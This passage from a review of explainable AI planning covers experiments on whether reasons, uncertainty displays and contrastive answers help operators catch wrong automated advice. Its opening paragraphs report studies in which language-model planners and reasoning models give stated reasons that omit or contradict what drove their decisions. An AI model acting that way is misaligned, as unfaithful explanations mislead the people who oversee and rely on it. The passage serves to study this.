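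The researchers then edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. The best planner's trajectory responded appropriately in 21 scenes and its reasons did in 12, but both responded appropriately and matched each other in only 5. So in most of the scenes where its trajectory was appropriate, its reasons did not account for it. The other planners had about 3 matching responses each, too small a difference to rank the planners. One planner's stated reasoning was to slow down for the cyclist, but its trajectory sped up. None of the planners was trained on AI-generated images, so the unfamiliar images may have caused some of the failures.

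Stated reasons can also omit things that influenced a decision. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave multiple-choice questions with misleading hints to 12 models that write working notes before they answer, and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. A reader who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of these cases, and in 11.8% neither the answer nor the notes acknowledged it. Such figures depend on how the responses are classified. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic methods of classifying the same kind of material put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%.

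*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that fails to mention a hint may only be incomplete, not unfaithful, because a model has limited space to write out everything that affected it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models could predict a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations, which corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. Both points seem right, but they offer a commander limited reassurance. An explanation that is informative on average can still omit the one influence that decided today's route, and the omission matters to the commander whether it counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

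Training models to answer correctly does not seem to make their citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, each trained to give correct answers, with their base models on four datasets. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no clear change in faithfulness, and in the other the trained agent's citations were slightly less faithful.

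Even a planner that passes the alteration test may be relying on poor information. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked agents questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as who would win a match. A panel of invented technical evidence moved them to act as much as a panel of facts did. The agents used the invented evidence, so an explanation that cited it would have been faithful, but it gave them no good reason to act.

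The test also can't reveal information that the planner never obtained. In *LifePlanner* (2026), a benchmark in which language models plan outings around a city, the models usually reported accurately the facts they had retrieved. But they often decided before they had collected all the evidence they needed, and their score for grounding plans in the required information fell to 64.6% on one group of tasks. One model had the facts it needed but still planned a tour of several shops by the shortest distance, without considering which would close first.

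## Experiments on showing reasons and uncertainty

Interviews can show that people want reasons for a planner's advice, but not whether the reasons improve their decisions. Experiments can test this because researchers know which plan is right in each trial. Many experiments on planning follow the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published through the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014.

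Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A fighter pilot may see three enemy aircraft, recognise what their formation means and predict whether they will attack. The transparency model sets out what an automated system should show so that its operator can understand the system in the same three ways. Applied to the relief convoy, its levels look like this:

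| Level | What the planner shows | Convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and proposed action | Take the bridge, to minimise average travel time |
| 2 | The reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | Flood risk is low, so the bridge averages 64 minutes and the long road takes 90 |
| 3 | The expected result and its uncertainty | Arrival after 40 minutes, or 160 if the bridge floods, which has a 20% chance |

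*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, notes that Chen and colleagues did not consider all three levels necessary in every situation. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result. Most experiments add each level to the previous ones, so displays with more kinds of information also take more reading. If people perform differently with the fullest display, the cause may be either the kind of information or the amount.

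### Uncrewed vehicles and two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to send uncrewed vehicles on missions. For each mission, software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three missions per block, Plan A was wrong because of information the software had not taken into account, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. Participants received messages with this kind of information before each mission.

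The simplest display showed only the plans. Another added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they suited the environment. The fullest display also pointed out what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect speed. The table gives the results Bhaskara reports. Its first row and last column are calculated from those results.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
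|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants with the simplest display did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always choosing Plan A. Reasons helped participants accept right plans and reject wrong ones. The statements about uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong plans, which is where an operator matters most in a safety-critical system. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

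The gain from the uncertainty statements is less certain than the percentages make it look. Each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so 14 percentage points amounts to about 0.4 more correct rejections per person. The statements always came with reasons, so the experiment can't show whether they would help on their own.

Stowers and colleagues used a similar task, but all their displays included reasons. Some also showed each plan's predicted performance on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest display added what was uncertain and how the software had dealt with it. For example, it might show that the length of a search was uncertain and that the software had assumed it would be short.

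In results from 2016, participants accepted correct plans most often with this fullest display and least often with reasons alone, but they rated the fullest display the least usable. Bhaskara points out that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) count a later paper by Stowers and colleagues, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), among the experiments in which transparency improved accuracy without slowing people down or adding to their workload. They also cite it as evidence that information about uncertain conditions can help people accept correct plans.

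### When more detail did not help

Bhaskara compared these early experiments with three others and found that adding information had no consistent effect:

| Experiment | Information added last | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues (2016) | Uncertain conditions | More wrong plans rejected; usability no higher than with reasons alone |
| Stowers and colleagues (2016) | Uncertain conditions and assumptions | Lowest usability ratings |
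| Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) | Uncertainty about predicted results | No clear gain in trust or situation awareness over simpler displays |
| Wright and colleagues (2015) | Predicted use of resources | More fuel used than with reasons alone |
| Wright and colleagues (2016) | Age of the report behind the advice | More wrong advice accepted than with reasons alone |

The results conflict most clearly on trust. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, only the display with both reasons and uncertainty raised participants' trust in the software's recommendations above its level with the simplest display. Selkowitz and colleagues tested a display for monitoring a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Trust rose when the display showed predicted results, but when it also showed uncertainty, trust was not clearly higher than with the simpler displays. Higher trust isn't always better,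 because people should trust a planner less if it is often wrong.

The 2016 experiment by Wright and colleagues is especially relevant to provenance. Participants guided a convoy while software recommended changes of route. They accepted wrong advice less often when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but this improvement disappeared when it also showed that the report of fog was an hour old. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. Someone who knows how quickly fog clears there can use an hour-old report, but anyone else has to guess whether it strengthens or weakens the case for changing route. The drone supervisors who saw little use in raw wind speeds had a similar problem.

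These displays also show different kinds of uncertainty. A statement that fog may affect a vehicle's speed describes uncertainty about one input to the plan. It doesn't give the probability that the recommendation is right, which may depend on several inputs at once.

### Reasons compared with a confidence label

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested the two kinds of information separately. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles that differed in travel time, fuel use and chance of being discovered. The screen showed the importance of each factor as a percentage, and symbols on a map marked rain and other conditions that would affect the vehicles. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The suggestion was right in 75% of the missions.

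For 100 missions, the display showed little more than how the Recommender weighted the three factors. For the other 100, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, which conditions it had counted and how it had calculated the scores. This made the Recommender's mistakes visible. For example, if it had left out rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart of its calculations. In some missions, the researchers included mistakes that were too small to make the advice wrong, so that participants couldn't simply reject any advice with a mistake in it.

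About half the participants also saw a confidence label with each suggestion. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%.

The fuller display improved participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.39 without confidence labels and 0.32 with them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Participants also decided faster and reported slightly less workload and more trust. The improvement came from accepting more right suggestions, but they did not reject more of the wrong ones, even though the evidence of the mistakes was on the screen.

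The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. But participants took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when the label was "somewhat confident", and accepted more of both when it was "highly confident". The labels therefore changed how readily participants agreed, but did not help them tell which advice was wrong. The fuller display did not alter this pattern, even though a "somewhat confident" label could have prompted participants to study the chart more closely.

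The labels could give only limited help, because the advice was more likely right than wrong even at 60%. Someone who relied only on the label would accept every suggestion, as they would without it, and be right 75% of the time.

People who also made their own checks could still have used the labels to decide how strong the evidence of a mistake should be before they rejected a suggestion. A rough calculation from signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgments, suggests that this would have helped only slightly. If people could tell right advice from wrong about as well as students did in a later version of the task, they would decide correctly in at most about 86% of missions without the labels and 88% with them.

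### When agreeing more is reasonable

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. In their experiment, participants were more inclined to agree with the advice when they saw the fuller display (d = 0.63 without labels and 0.45 with them). They mention two earlier experiments with the same result. They also mention one by Bhaskara and others in which people with more information rejected fewer wrong suggestions and became worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

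When advice is usually right, though, someone who is unsure should lean towards accepting it. In the follow-up experiment described below, the advice was right in 80% of missions. Participants had an average bias of −0.30 with the simpler display and −0.48 with the fuller one, where negative numbers mean a tendency to agree. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice were equally bad, the best bias for people of their ability would be about −0.75, so the fuller display moved them closer to the ideal.

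The best bias depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting wrong advice did four times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best bias in this task would be zero, and the fuller display would have moved people further from it. In air traffic control, accepting a bad manoeuvre may put two aircraft on course for a collision, while rejecting a good one may only add a few miles to a flight. A display that leads people to accept more advice, whether right or wrong, could therefore improve a delivery service but make air traffic control more dangerous.

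### Reasons without advice, and reasons on request

People might read explanations more carefully if they are not also given a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same kind of vehicle task. They varied the amount of additional information between groups, and every participant worked both with and without recommendations. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

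Participants were better at detecting inaccurate information when they had no recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they must decide for themselves. But participants chose the right vehicle more often, and faster, when they had a recommendation. Additional information made them faster and reduced their workload, but it significantly improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation.

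A planner could also let people ask for its reasons, as the air traffic controller who wanted a "Why?" button suggested. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, expected that people would study additional information more carefully if they had chosen to see it. In their first experiment, 73 students completed 50 missions with the simpler display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 with a choice between the two. In the second, 88 students did the same with a few changes to the task.

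Participants chose the fuller display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. The average difficulty rating was 5.5 out of 10 when they chose it and 3.9 when they didn't. The stakes made no clear difference. Participants chose it in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, even though a mistake in a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Twelve of the 73 participants in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it.

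Letting participants choose whether to look at more information did not improve accuracy in either experiment. In the first, participants accepted 91% of correct suggestions when they could choose, compared with 88% with the simpler display and 92% with the fuller one. Having the choice also made them more inclined to agree with suggestions than the simpler display did, and they reported more workload in the block with a choice than in the one without. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look at more information also takes effort.

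This experiment was a weak test of explanations on request, because the fuller display didn't help participants tell right advice from wrong even when they had no choice about seeing it. The researchers suspected that switching between displays from one mission to the next had stopped participants from learning to use the fuller one. In the second experiment they put each display in its own block, but the fuller display still didn't improve accuracy overall. It did improve accuracy when they combined their results to date from this kind of task. The benefit seems real but too small or too dependent on the details of the task to appear in every experiment.

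Explanations on request may still suit people who dislike clutter. But safety can't depend on users asking for an explanation when the stakes are high, since these students did not use the fuller display in most high-risk missions.

### Probabilities outside planning

Showing a system's current confidence can help people use other kinds of automated advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compare their results with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Some pilots saw a graph of the system's current confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice.

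The confidence levels in that experiment were much more informative than the labels for the vehicle task. The advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low, so the best response to low-confidence advice was usually to do the opposite. If there were only two options and half the advice had each confidence level, a pilot who accepted all the advice would be right 57% of the time, and one who reversed the low-confidence advice would be right 82% of the time. Some pilots made it a rule to reject all low-confidence advice, including the 25% that was right.

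Other results are less encouraging. In experiments published in 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an automated aid. They expressed the aid's certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1 and as a percentage. None of these improved people's use of the aid, so using words instead of numbers probably wasn't the only reason the labels in the vehicle task didn't help.

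Graded alarms, by contrast, have helped in experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey. An ordinary alarm might only signal that a value is too high, while a graded one can also signal that it is *possibly* too high. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that participants in those experiments were doing another task at the same time. People who can't check every alarm benefit from seeing quickly which ones to check first. In the vehicle task, participants had nothing else to do and could check every suggestion.

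A confidence figure is therefore most useful when it can change the decision or help people divide their attention. Neither use requires them to know why the system is uncertain. The convoy would take the long road if the flood probability were 50%, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. An air traffic controller with a dozen proposed manoeuvres to review could examine the low-confidence ones first.

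All of this assumes the confidence figure is accurate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that it will be misleading if the system lacks information that affects the result, such as the bridge's weight limit in the convoy example. A commander who relaxes when the figure is high would then be less likely to notice the problem.

### Trials with air traffic controllers

The ARTIMATION project tested explanations on people trained or training as air traffic controllers. For *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 experts, mostly instructors and the rest former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched simulated traffic with aircraft on conflicting paths, then saw a solution from a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly alters and combines candidate solutions and keeps mostly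 the better ones. They had up to a minute to study this solution before drawing their own.

The researchers compared three displays:

- The "black box" showed the proposed paths, the instructions to give the pilots and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added areas in green and red to show which changes of path the algorithm had found safe or unsafe.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the last moment at which the controller could still act.

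All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it was simple and let them decide faster. Of the 10 students, 6 preferred the black box, 3 the heat map and 1 the storyboard. Across both groups, participants found the solution easier to understand with the black box than with the storyboard, but their trust in it did not differ significantly between displays. The experts worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar and that the storyboard would take too much of their attention. Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training or to review events afterwards, but not during urgent decisions.

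This result is weaker evidence against explanation than the name "black box" suggests, because that display showed both the proposed action and the expected separation, the consequence that the controllers surveyed by Zou and Borst cared about most. In the transparency model, this covers level 1 and part of level 3. The display left out the reasons, so it was close to what Chen and colleagues suggested for situations with little time. The trial is evidence against adding a picture of the algorithm's search to that information, but it doesn't show that controllers would have been satisfied with only an instruction to turn left.

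The trial also compared participants' opinions rather than the quality of their decisions. Participants drew their own solutions, but Hurter and colleagues do not report whether any display led to better or faster ones, and the work performance scores are participants' own ratings. This distinction matters because, in some of the vehicle experiments, more information raised students' trust but also led them to accept more wrong suggestions.

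Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, reach a more positive conclusion about the heat map. Their study doesn't provide independent support, because it analyses data from the same 21 people. They estimated mental workload from electrical activity in the brain, dividing the strength of one rhythm at the front of the head by that of another further back. The estimate was lower with the heat map than with the black box (p = 0.034). The heat map may have made the conflict easier to understand, but workload can also fall because people check less. Without a record of errors, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

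The two papers contradict each other on whether people wanted to use the heat map. Both combine answers to the same two questions, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues report that acceptability was significantly higher with the black box, whereas Cartocci and colleagues, in the later paper, report that willingness was significantly higher with the heat map. The earlier result is easier to believe. Hurter and colleagues give average ratings for both questions, which favour the black box by 3.2 to 2.2 and by 3.8 to 2.7. Cartocci and colleagues' statistical test establishes a difference but not its direction, and they write in their summary of the interviews that the experts favoured the black box.

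Fennedy and colleagues cite the MAHALO project, which found no main effect of transparency. This result is also inconclusive, because an average over all the conditions of an experiment can hide a display that helps some controllers and hinders others. Overall, the air traffic trials give little reason to expect that showing more of a planner's reasoning during live control improves decisions, but they don't show that it makes them worse.

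### What students can show about experts

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from students with less than an hour of training in an invented task. These experiments are good at isolating causes because every participant starts with roughly the same knowledge, the right answer is certain, and researchers can repeat a mission with a single change to the display. If more information makes people accept more advice without catching more mistakes, designers of professional systems should test for the same problem.

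The size of an effect is harder to transfer between students and experts. Experts may already know the reasons shown, so showing them would add nothing. They may also recognise a faulty reason at once, while a student would need most of the 25 seconds. In the ARTIMATION debriefings, experts tended to treat their own solution as the standard for judging the proposed one. Students gave both solutions equal weight, and some began to doubt their own when the two differed. More information could therefore increase students' agreement with the proposed solution while giving experts more grounds to disagree with it.

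The tasks also differ from most professional work. The software was wrong in 20% to 37.5% of missions, and in the Australian experiments participants learned after every mission whether they had been right. A professional may see a planner fail once in several hundred cases and learn the result weeks later, or never. People in that position get far less practice at detecting mistakes and have more reason to stop looking for them. Professionals also often supervise a system that is already acting, instead of judging one proposal at a time.

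Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that transparency has generally improved performance in experiments with experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plants, ship navigation and supervision of automated cars. The benefits are therefore probably not limited to students. They also report that the effect of transparency is hard to separate from other factors in such settings, so those experiments don't show which kinds of information improve performance.

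### Specific doubts and bare numbers

One possible explanation for these differing results is that people benefit more from a reason tied to a specific doubt than from a bare confidence figure. The convoy commander knows what to check after reading "the river gauge may be faulty", but not after reading only "80% confident".

The vehicle experiments provide some support for naming particular uncertainties. When Mercado and colleagues did so, participants rejected 81% of wrong plans instead of 67%. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave only an overall confidence level, which made participants more cautious but no better at spotting mistakes. The numerical ratings and percentages in the dot experiments didn't help either.

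Several other results do not fit. The pilots who received advice about ice benefited from a confidence level that named no cause, and graded alarms don't need to name one either. Specific details also don't always help. Giving the age of the fog report, a specific detail, cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. Selkowitz and colleagues marked particular hazards as uncertain on their display and found no clear gain.

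The result for the fuller display in the 2024 experiment also fits this idea poorly. The display contained evidence that a suggestion was wrong, such as a rain symbol missing from the chart, yet participants did not reject more of the wrong suggestions. However, it did not point out the omission, so participants had to compare the chart with the map to find it. Unlike a reason that contains a mistake, a warning about where the mistake might be saves people that search.

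A better explanation may be that information helps when people can act on it in the time they have. They can act on a confidence figure if it can change their choice or show them where to look first. They can act on a specific doubt if they have the missing information or can get it quickly. The participants in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues had received messages about the commander's intentions, so a reminder that the plan depended on uncertain conditions may have prompted them to use what they knew. People who can't tell what an hour-old fog report implies have no such knowledge to use. This explanation fits more of the results, but it was developed after them, so they don't test it.

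A fair test would give people the same advice in four versions: with no statement of uncertainty, with a percentage, with a specific doubt, and with both. In some trials, the advice would be wrong because of the factor named in the doubt, and in others because of something the software had missed. The latter matter because the software can only raise doubts about factors in its model. A warning about the river gauge might lead the commander to check the gauge and forget to ask whether the bridge can carry the trucks.

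## Experiments on contrastive and counterfactual answers

In the vehicle experiments, everyone with a given display saw the same kind of information, whatever they doubted about the plan. A system that answers questions can address a person's specific doubt. Researchers can test such answers by asking people how well they understand a plan, or by giving them a task that requires understanding, such as finding a better plan or solving a new case without help.

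### Asking which wishes conflict

Eifler and colleagues tested answers of the form "because then we would have to give up q" on people recruited online, using three planning problems. The first was the parent's afternoon, with its 13 desirable properties. In the second, two trucks with limited fuel had to deliver five packages. In the third, a Mars rover with limited power, storage and time had to take images and soil samples and send the data to a satellite.

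Each property was worth a fixed number of points. Participants ticked the properties they wanted, the planner looked for a plan with all of them, and participants could then change their selection and try again. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points, so participants had to find the best combination themselves. They earned £5, plus a bonus of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the maximum score, £2 for 80% or £2.50 for 100%.

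For each problem, 20 people could ask why a plan lacked a property or why no plan existed, and 20 could not. In the parent's afternoon problem, those who could ask found clearly better plans in the same amount of time. The results were weaker in the delivery problem, where the group with explanations was ahead only after the first 12 minutes, and in the rover problem, where it was ahead only during the first 21 minutes. Eifler and colleagues think this is mainly because of how difficult the problems were. In the delivery problem, people without explanations reached 60% of the maximum within six minutes, so they had little need of help. The rover problem was hard even with help, and both groups had reached only about 80% after half an hour.

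The groups were not fully comparable, because Eifler and colleagues removed 11 of the 50 people with access to explanations for asking no questions, but only 2 of the 36 people in the other group, for not completing the study properly. The results for the group with explanations therefore describe people who used them, who may also have been more diligent. In the parent's afternoon, the researchers removed nobody, but 14 of the 20 people with explanations had already passed the filter in the delivery problem.

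Experience with the software seemed to matter. In the rover problem, returning participants did better than new ones, and explanations made a larger difference for them. But there were only 17 returning participants, 7 with explanations and 10 without. Participants who asked more questions also tended to find better plans, though the correlation was not statistically significant in any of the three problems.

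The better plans suggest that participants understood the conflicts better, but plan quality is not a direct test of understanding. Someone could look up each conflict, act on it and remember nothing afterwards. The points were also fixed, whereas Eifler and colleagues had in mind a task in which experts are still deciding how much each wish matters. If the points were known in advance, an optimising planner could find the best plan without human help.

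Participants who received no explanations also wrote down what they would have liked to ask. Seven wanted to know which properties conflicted, and three asked about particular actions in the plan. The most common request, from 13 people, was to clarify the rules, which a list of conflicts does not do. For example, participants wanted to know whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

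### Satisfaction with an answer

After their puzzle study, Krarup and colleagues tested their software for hypothetical plans on 20 volunteers, including students, engineers and software developers. The volunteers imagined working in the warehouse where the robots Tom and Jerry deliver pallets, and questioned the plan until they felt they understood it or no longer found the software useful.

The researchers randomly assigned ten people to use the full software, which coloured the differences between the original and hypothetical plans and highlighted their costs. The other ten saw the two plans side by side without these aids. Because both groups received answers to contrastive questions, the experiment tested ways of presenting a comparison but didn't test whether people need one.

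People with the full software asked more questions on average (5.1 vs. 3.7) and spent slightly longer on the task (24 minutes vs. 21). Their median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 in the other group. Krarup and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (t = 5.57, p of about 0.0000001). These t and p values fit a test on about 160 independent ratings, which suggests the analysis counted each person's answers to several items separately. With only 20 people, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

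On the satisfaction scale, people rate whether they feel they understand the system. Krarup and colleagues did not test whether participants could explain why Jerry had to wait for Tom or predict the effect of another change. In written comments, participants said the comparisons helped them see what was possible, but several also wanted the logic behind an action or an argument for choosing one thing over another. In the example of Rover 0's rock sample, the hypothetical plans did not give these reasons either.

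*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) also relied on ratings. Its 29 participants, all experienced roboticists, rated ready-made answers, including the one that gave a low time limit as the reason for a worse path. The median rating was 6 out of 7 for every kind of answer, compared with 4 for the way participants' usual planners explained failures.

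The participants did not choose the questions or need the answers for a task of their own. Some of their comments also suggest that fixing the planner would be better than explaining its failure. One answer was that the planner had failed because of its starting guess and would succeed with another. Three participants replied that the planner should have tried several starting guesses.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *RADAR-X* (2022), studied which question people choose when they have their own plan in mind. They asked 35 students to pick a plan for a delivery problem, then showed them a different plan that the system had suggested. The system's plan broke the rules as the students knew them, because the researchers had withheld some information. Of the 32 students who asked for an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their plan, and 20 asked why it had suggested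 its own plan over all others.

That share of questions about a specific alternative is much smaller than the puzzle study might suggest, even though every student had just chosen an alternative. Other settings prompt different questions. Krarup and colleagues cite a study of the strategy game StarCraft by Penney and others (2018), in which over 70% of questions began with "what", because players needed information that the game had hidden from them.

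In the RADAR-X study, students who asked about their own plan learned one missing fact and could then ask for another, while those who asked about the system's plan learned both facts at once. The system's plan was acceptable to 83% of those who received the facts one after the other and 42% of those who received them together. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that too much information at once is hard to take in. But the groups were small and self-selected, so the students who accepted the plan might have done so however they received the facts.

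### Shorter answers from a goal-driven agent

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied software that chooses actions using its beliefs, its goals and a stored set of ways to achieve them. In one example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card so that it can use the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
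- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office, so it couldn't get coffee there.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

If someone asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the software removes from the full answer any reason that applies equally to both actions. Only two parts remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length as the full answer grew beyond ten parts.

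Winikoff then showed people three situations involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. Each participant saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff excluded 57 people who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104 for the analysis. Inconsistent answers accounted for 27 of the exclusions, which is a concern because the study's clearest result is about trust.

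When participants later compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. The choice of foil may account for some of this. In one situation, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. The software left out the fact that the pancake was ready, because it had to be ready in either case. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have needed that fact.

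The median trust rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. Participants with contrastive explanations also reported better understanding, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the six situations (p = 0.041). If there were no real difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Winikoff asked participants whether they understood the system but did not test their understanding.

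More surprisingly, neither kind of explanation clearly improved trust over no explanation. In two situations, people who saw the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or complex, and warns that providing explanations carries a risk. Winikoff treats these systems as trustworthy, so the loss of confidence was unwelcome, but it could be useful when a system is wrong.

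Winikoff also cites a study by Omeiza and others on automated cars that is relevant to people accountable for a plan. Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding over ordinary "why" explanations, but they made people better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

### Contrasting the advice with a likely choice

In these systems, the user or the study designer has to supply the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, instead predicted the foil with a model trained on the choices of people who had worked without help. They then contrasted the AI's advice with the choice that most people would probably make.

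Their 628 participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. According to the display, many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggested pilates because it does much more for flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle. An ordinary explanation gave only the reasons in favour of pilates.

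Participants completed five tasks alone, 14 with the kind of help they had been assigned and then five more alone. The last five tested what they had learned:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards, adjusted for earlier performance |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Advice with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
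| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

The predicted contrast led to about 0.4 more correct answers out of five than the ordinary explanation, a statistically significant difference with an effect size of 0.35. Buçinca and colleagues measured learning in a single session, so the benefit may not last.

The comparison with the group that had no AI help is less reliable than the comparisons between explanations, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% during the 14 tasks only from the groups that had AI help. This left more of the weakest participants in the group without help.

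Participants who chose first and then saw the AI's suggestion contrasted with their own choice did not learn significantly more than those who received ordinary explanations. When their choice matched the AI's suggestion, there was nothing to contrast, so they also received an ordinary explanation. The result is surprising because a person's own choice might be expected to be the best foil, since it doesn't have to be predicted. It is also convenient for planning systems, because predicting a foil from past decisions could save a busy commander from entering an alternative.

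A contrast can also draw attention away from better options. The AI in this experiment was right about 71% of the time. When it was wrong, the researchers made it suggest the most likely human mistake and contrast it with the next most likely one, so both options were wrong. Similarly, a planner that compared only the bridge and the long road would leave out the option of sending half the convoy each way.

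### Can a counterfactual answer cause over-reliance?

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong. Questioning a plan should reduce over-reliance when the planner has simply failed to find a better plan, because the answer may reveal that plan. Krarup and colleagues put random questions to their planner one at a time, and some of the answers revealed better plans.

Errors in the planner's model are more dangerous because they affect both the plan and the answers about it. If the planner's data lack the bridge's weight limit, comparing the bridge with the long road may make a commander more confident in the bridge without testing whether it can carry the trucks. Asking more questions would not help if every answer relied on the same incomplete data.

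The planner studies do not show how often people become too willing to agree with the system, because none of their designs could detect it. Eifler and colleagues scored the plans that people built, not their response to bad advice. Valmeekam and colleagues made the system's plan the right one once students knew all the rules, so accepting it was always correct. Winikoff measured trust in trustworthy systems.

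Evidence from other tasks is mixed and less direct. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models helped people check facts. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced over-reliance on the model's wrong predictions. With only two possible verdicts, an explanation for the other verdict is close to a counterfactual one. Buçinca and colleagues also cite studies in which showing the model's top two predictions, or a second opinion, reduced over-reliance in some situations.

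Answers to "what if" questions may also teach people less than answers to "why" questions. Krarup and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that compared explanations answering "why", "why not", "how" and "what if" questions. The "why" and "why not" explanations improved people's understanding the most. This is a reason not to assume that people who can explore alternatives will learn how a system works, though it doesn't show that "what if" answers cause harm.

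To find out whether counterfactual answers cause over-reliance on planners, an experiment would have to include some plans that are wrong because the planner missed a better one and others that are wrong because data was missing. People who get counterfactual answers should reject more of the first kind. If they also accept more of the second kind, the answers have made them overconfident.

### Evidence without a recommendation

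Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a larger change called evaluative AI, in which a system gives people evidence for and against each option they are considering instead of recommending one and defending it. A doctor might see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis without being told which to choose. The system would still use planning and optimisation to assess the options, and contrastive explanation could supply some of the evidence.

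For the convoy, the system would give the bridge's shorter average time as evidence for taking the bridge and the chance of missing the deadline as evidence against it, if someone has told the system to report late arrivals.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) put the proposal into practice in *Towards the New XAI* using weight of evidence. In its basic form, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. The weight is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it.

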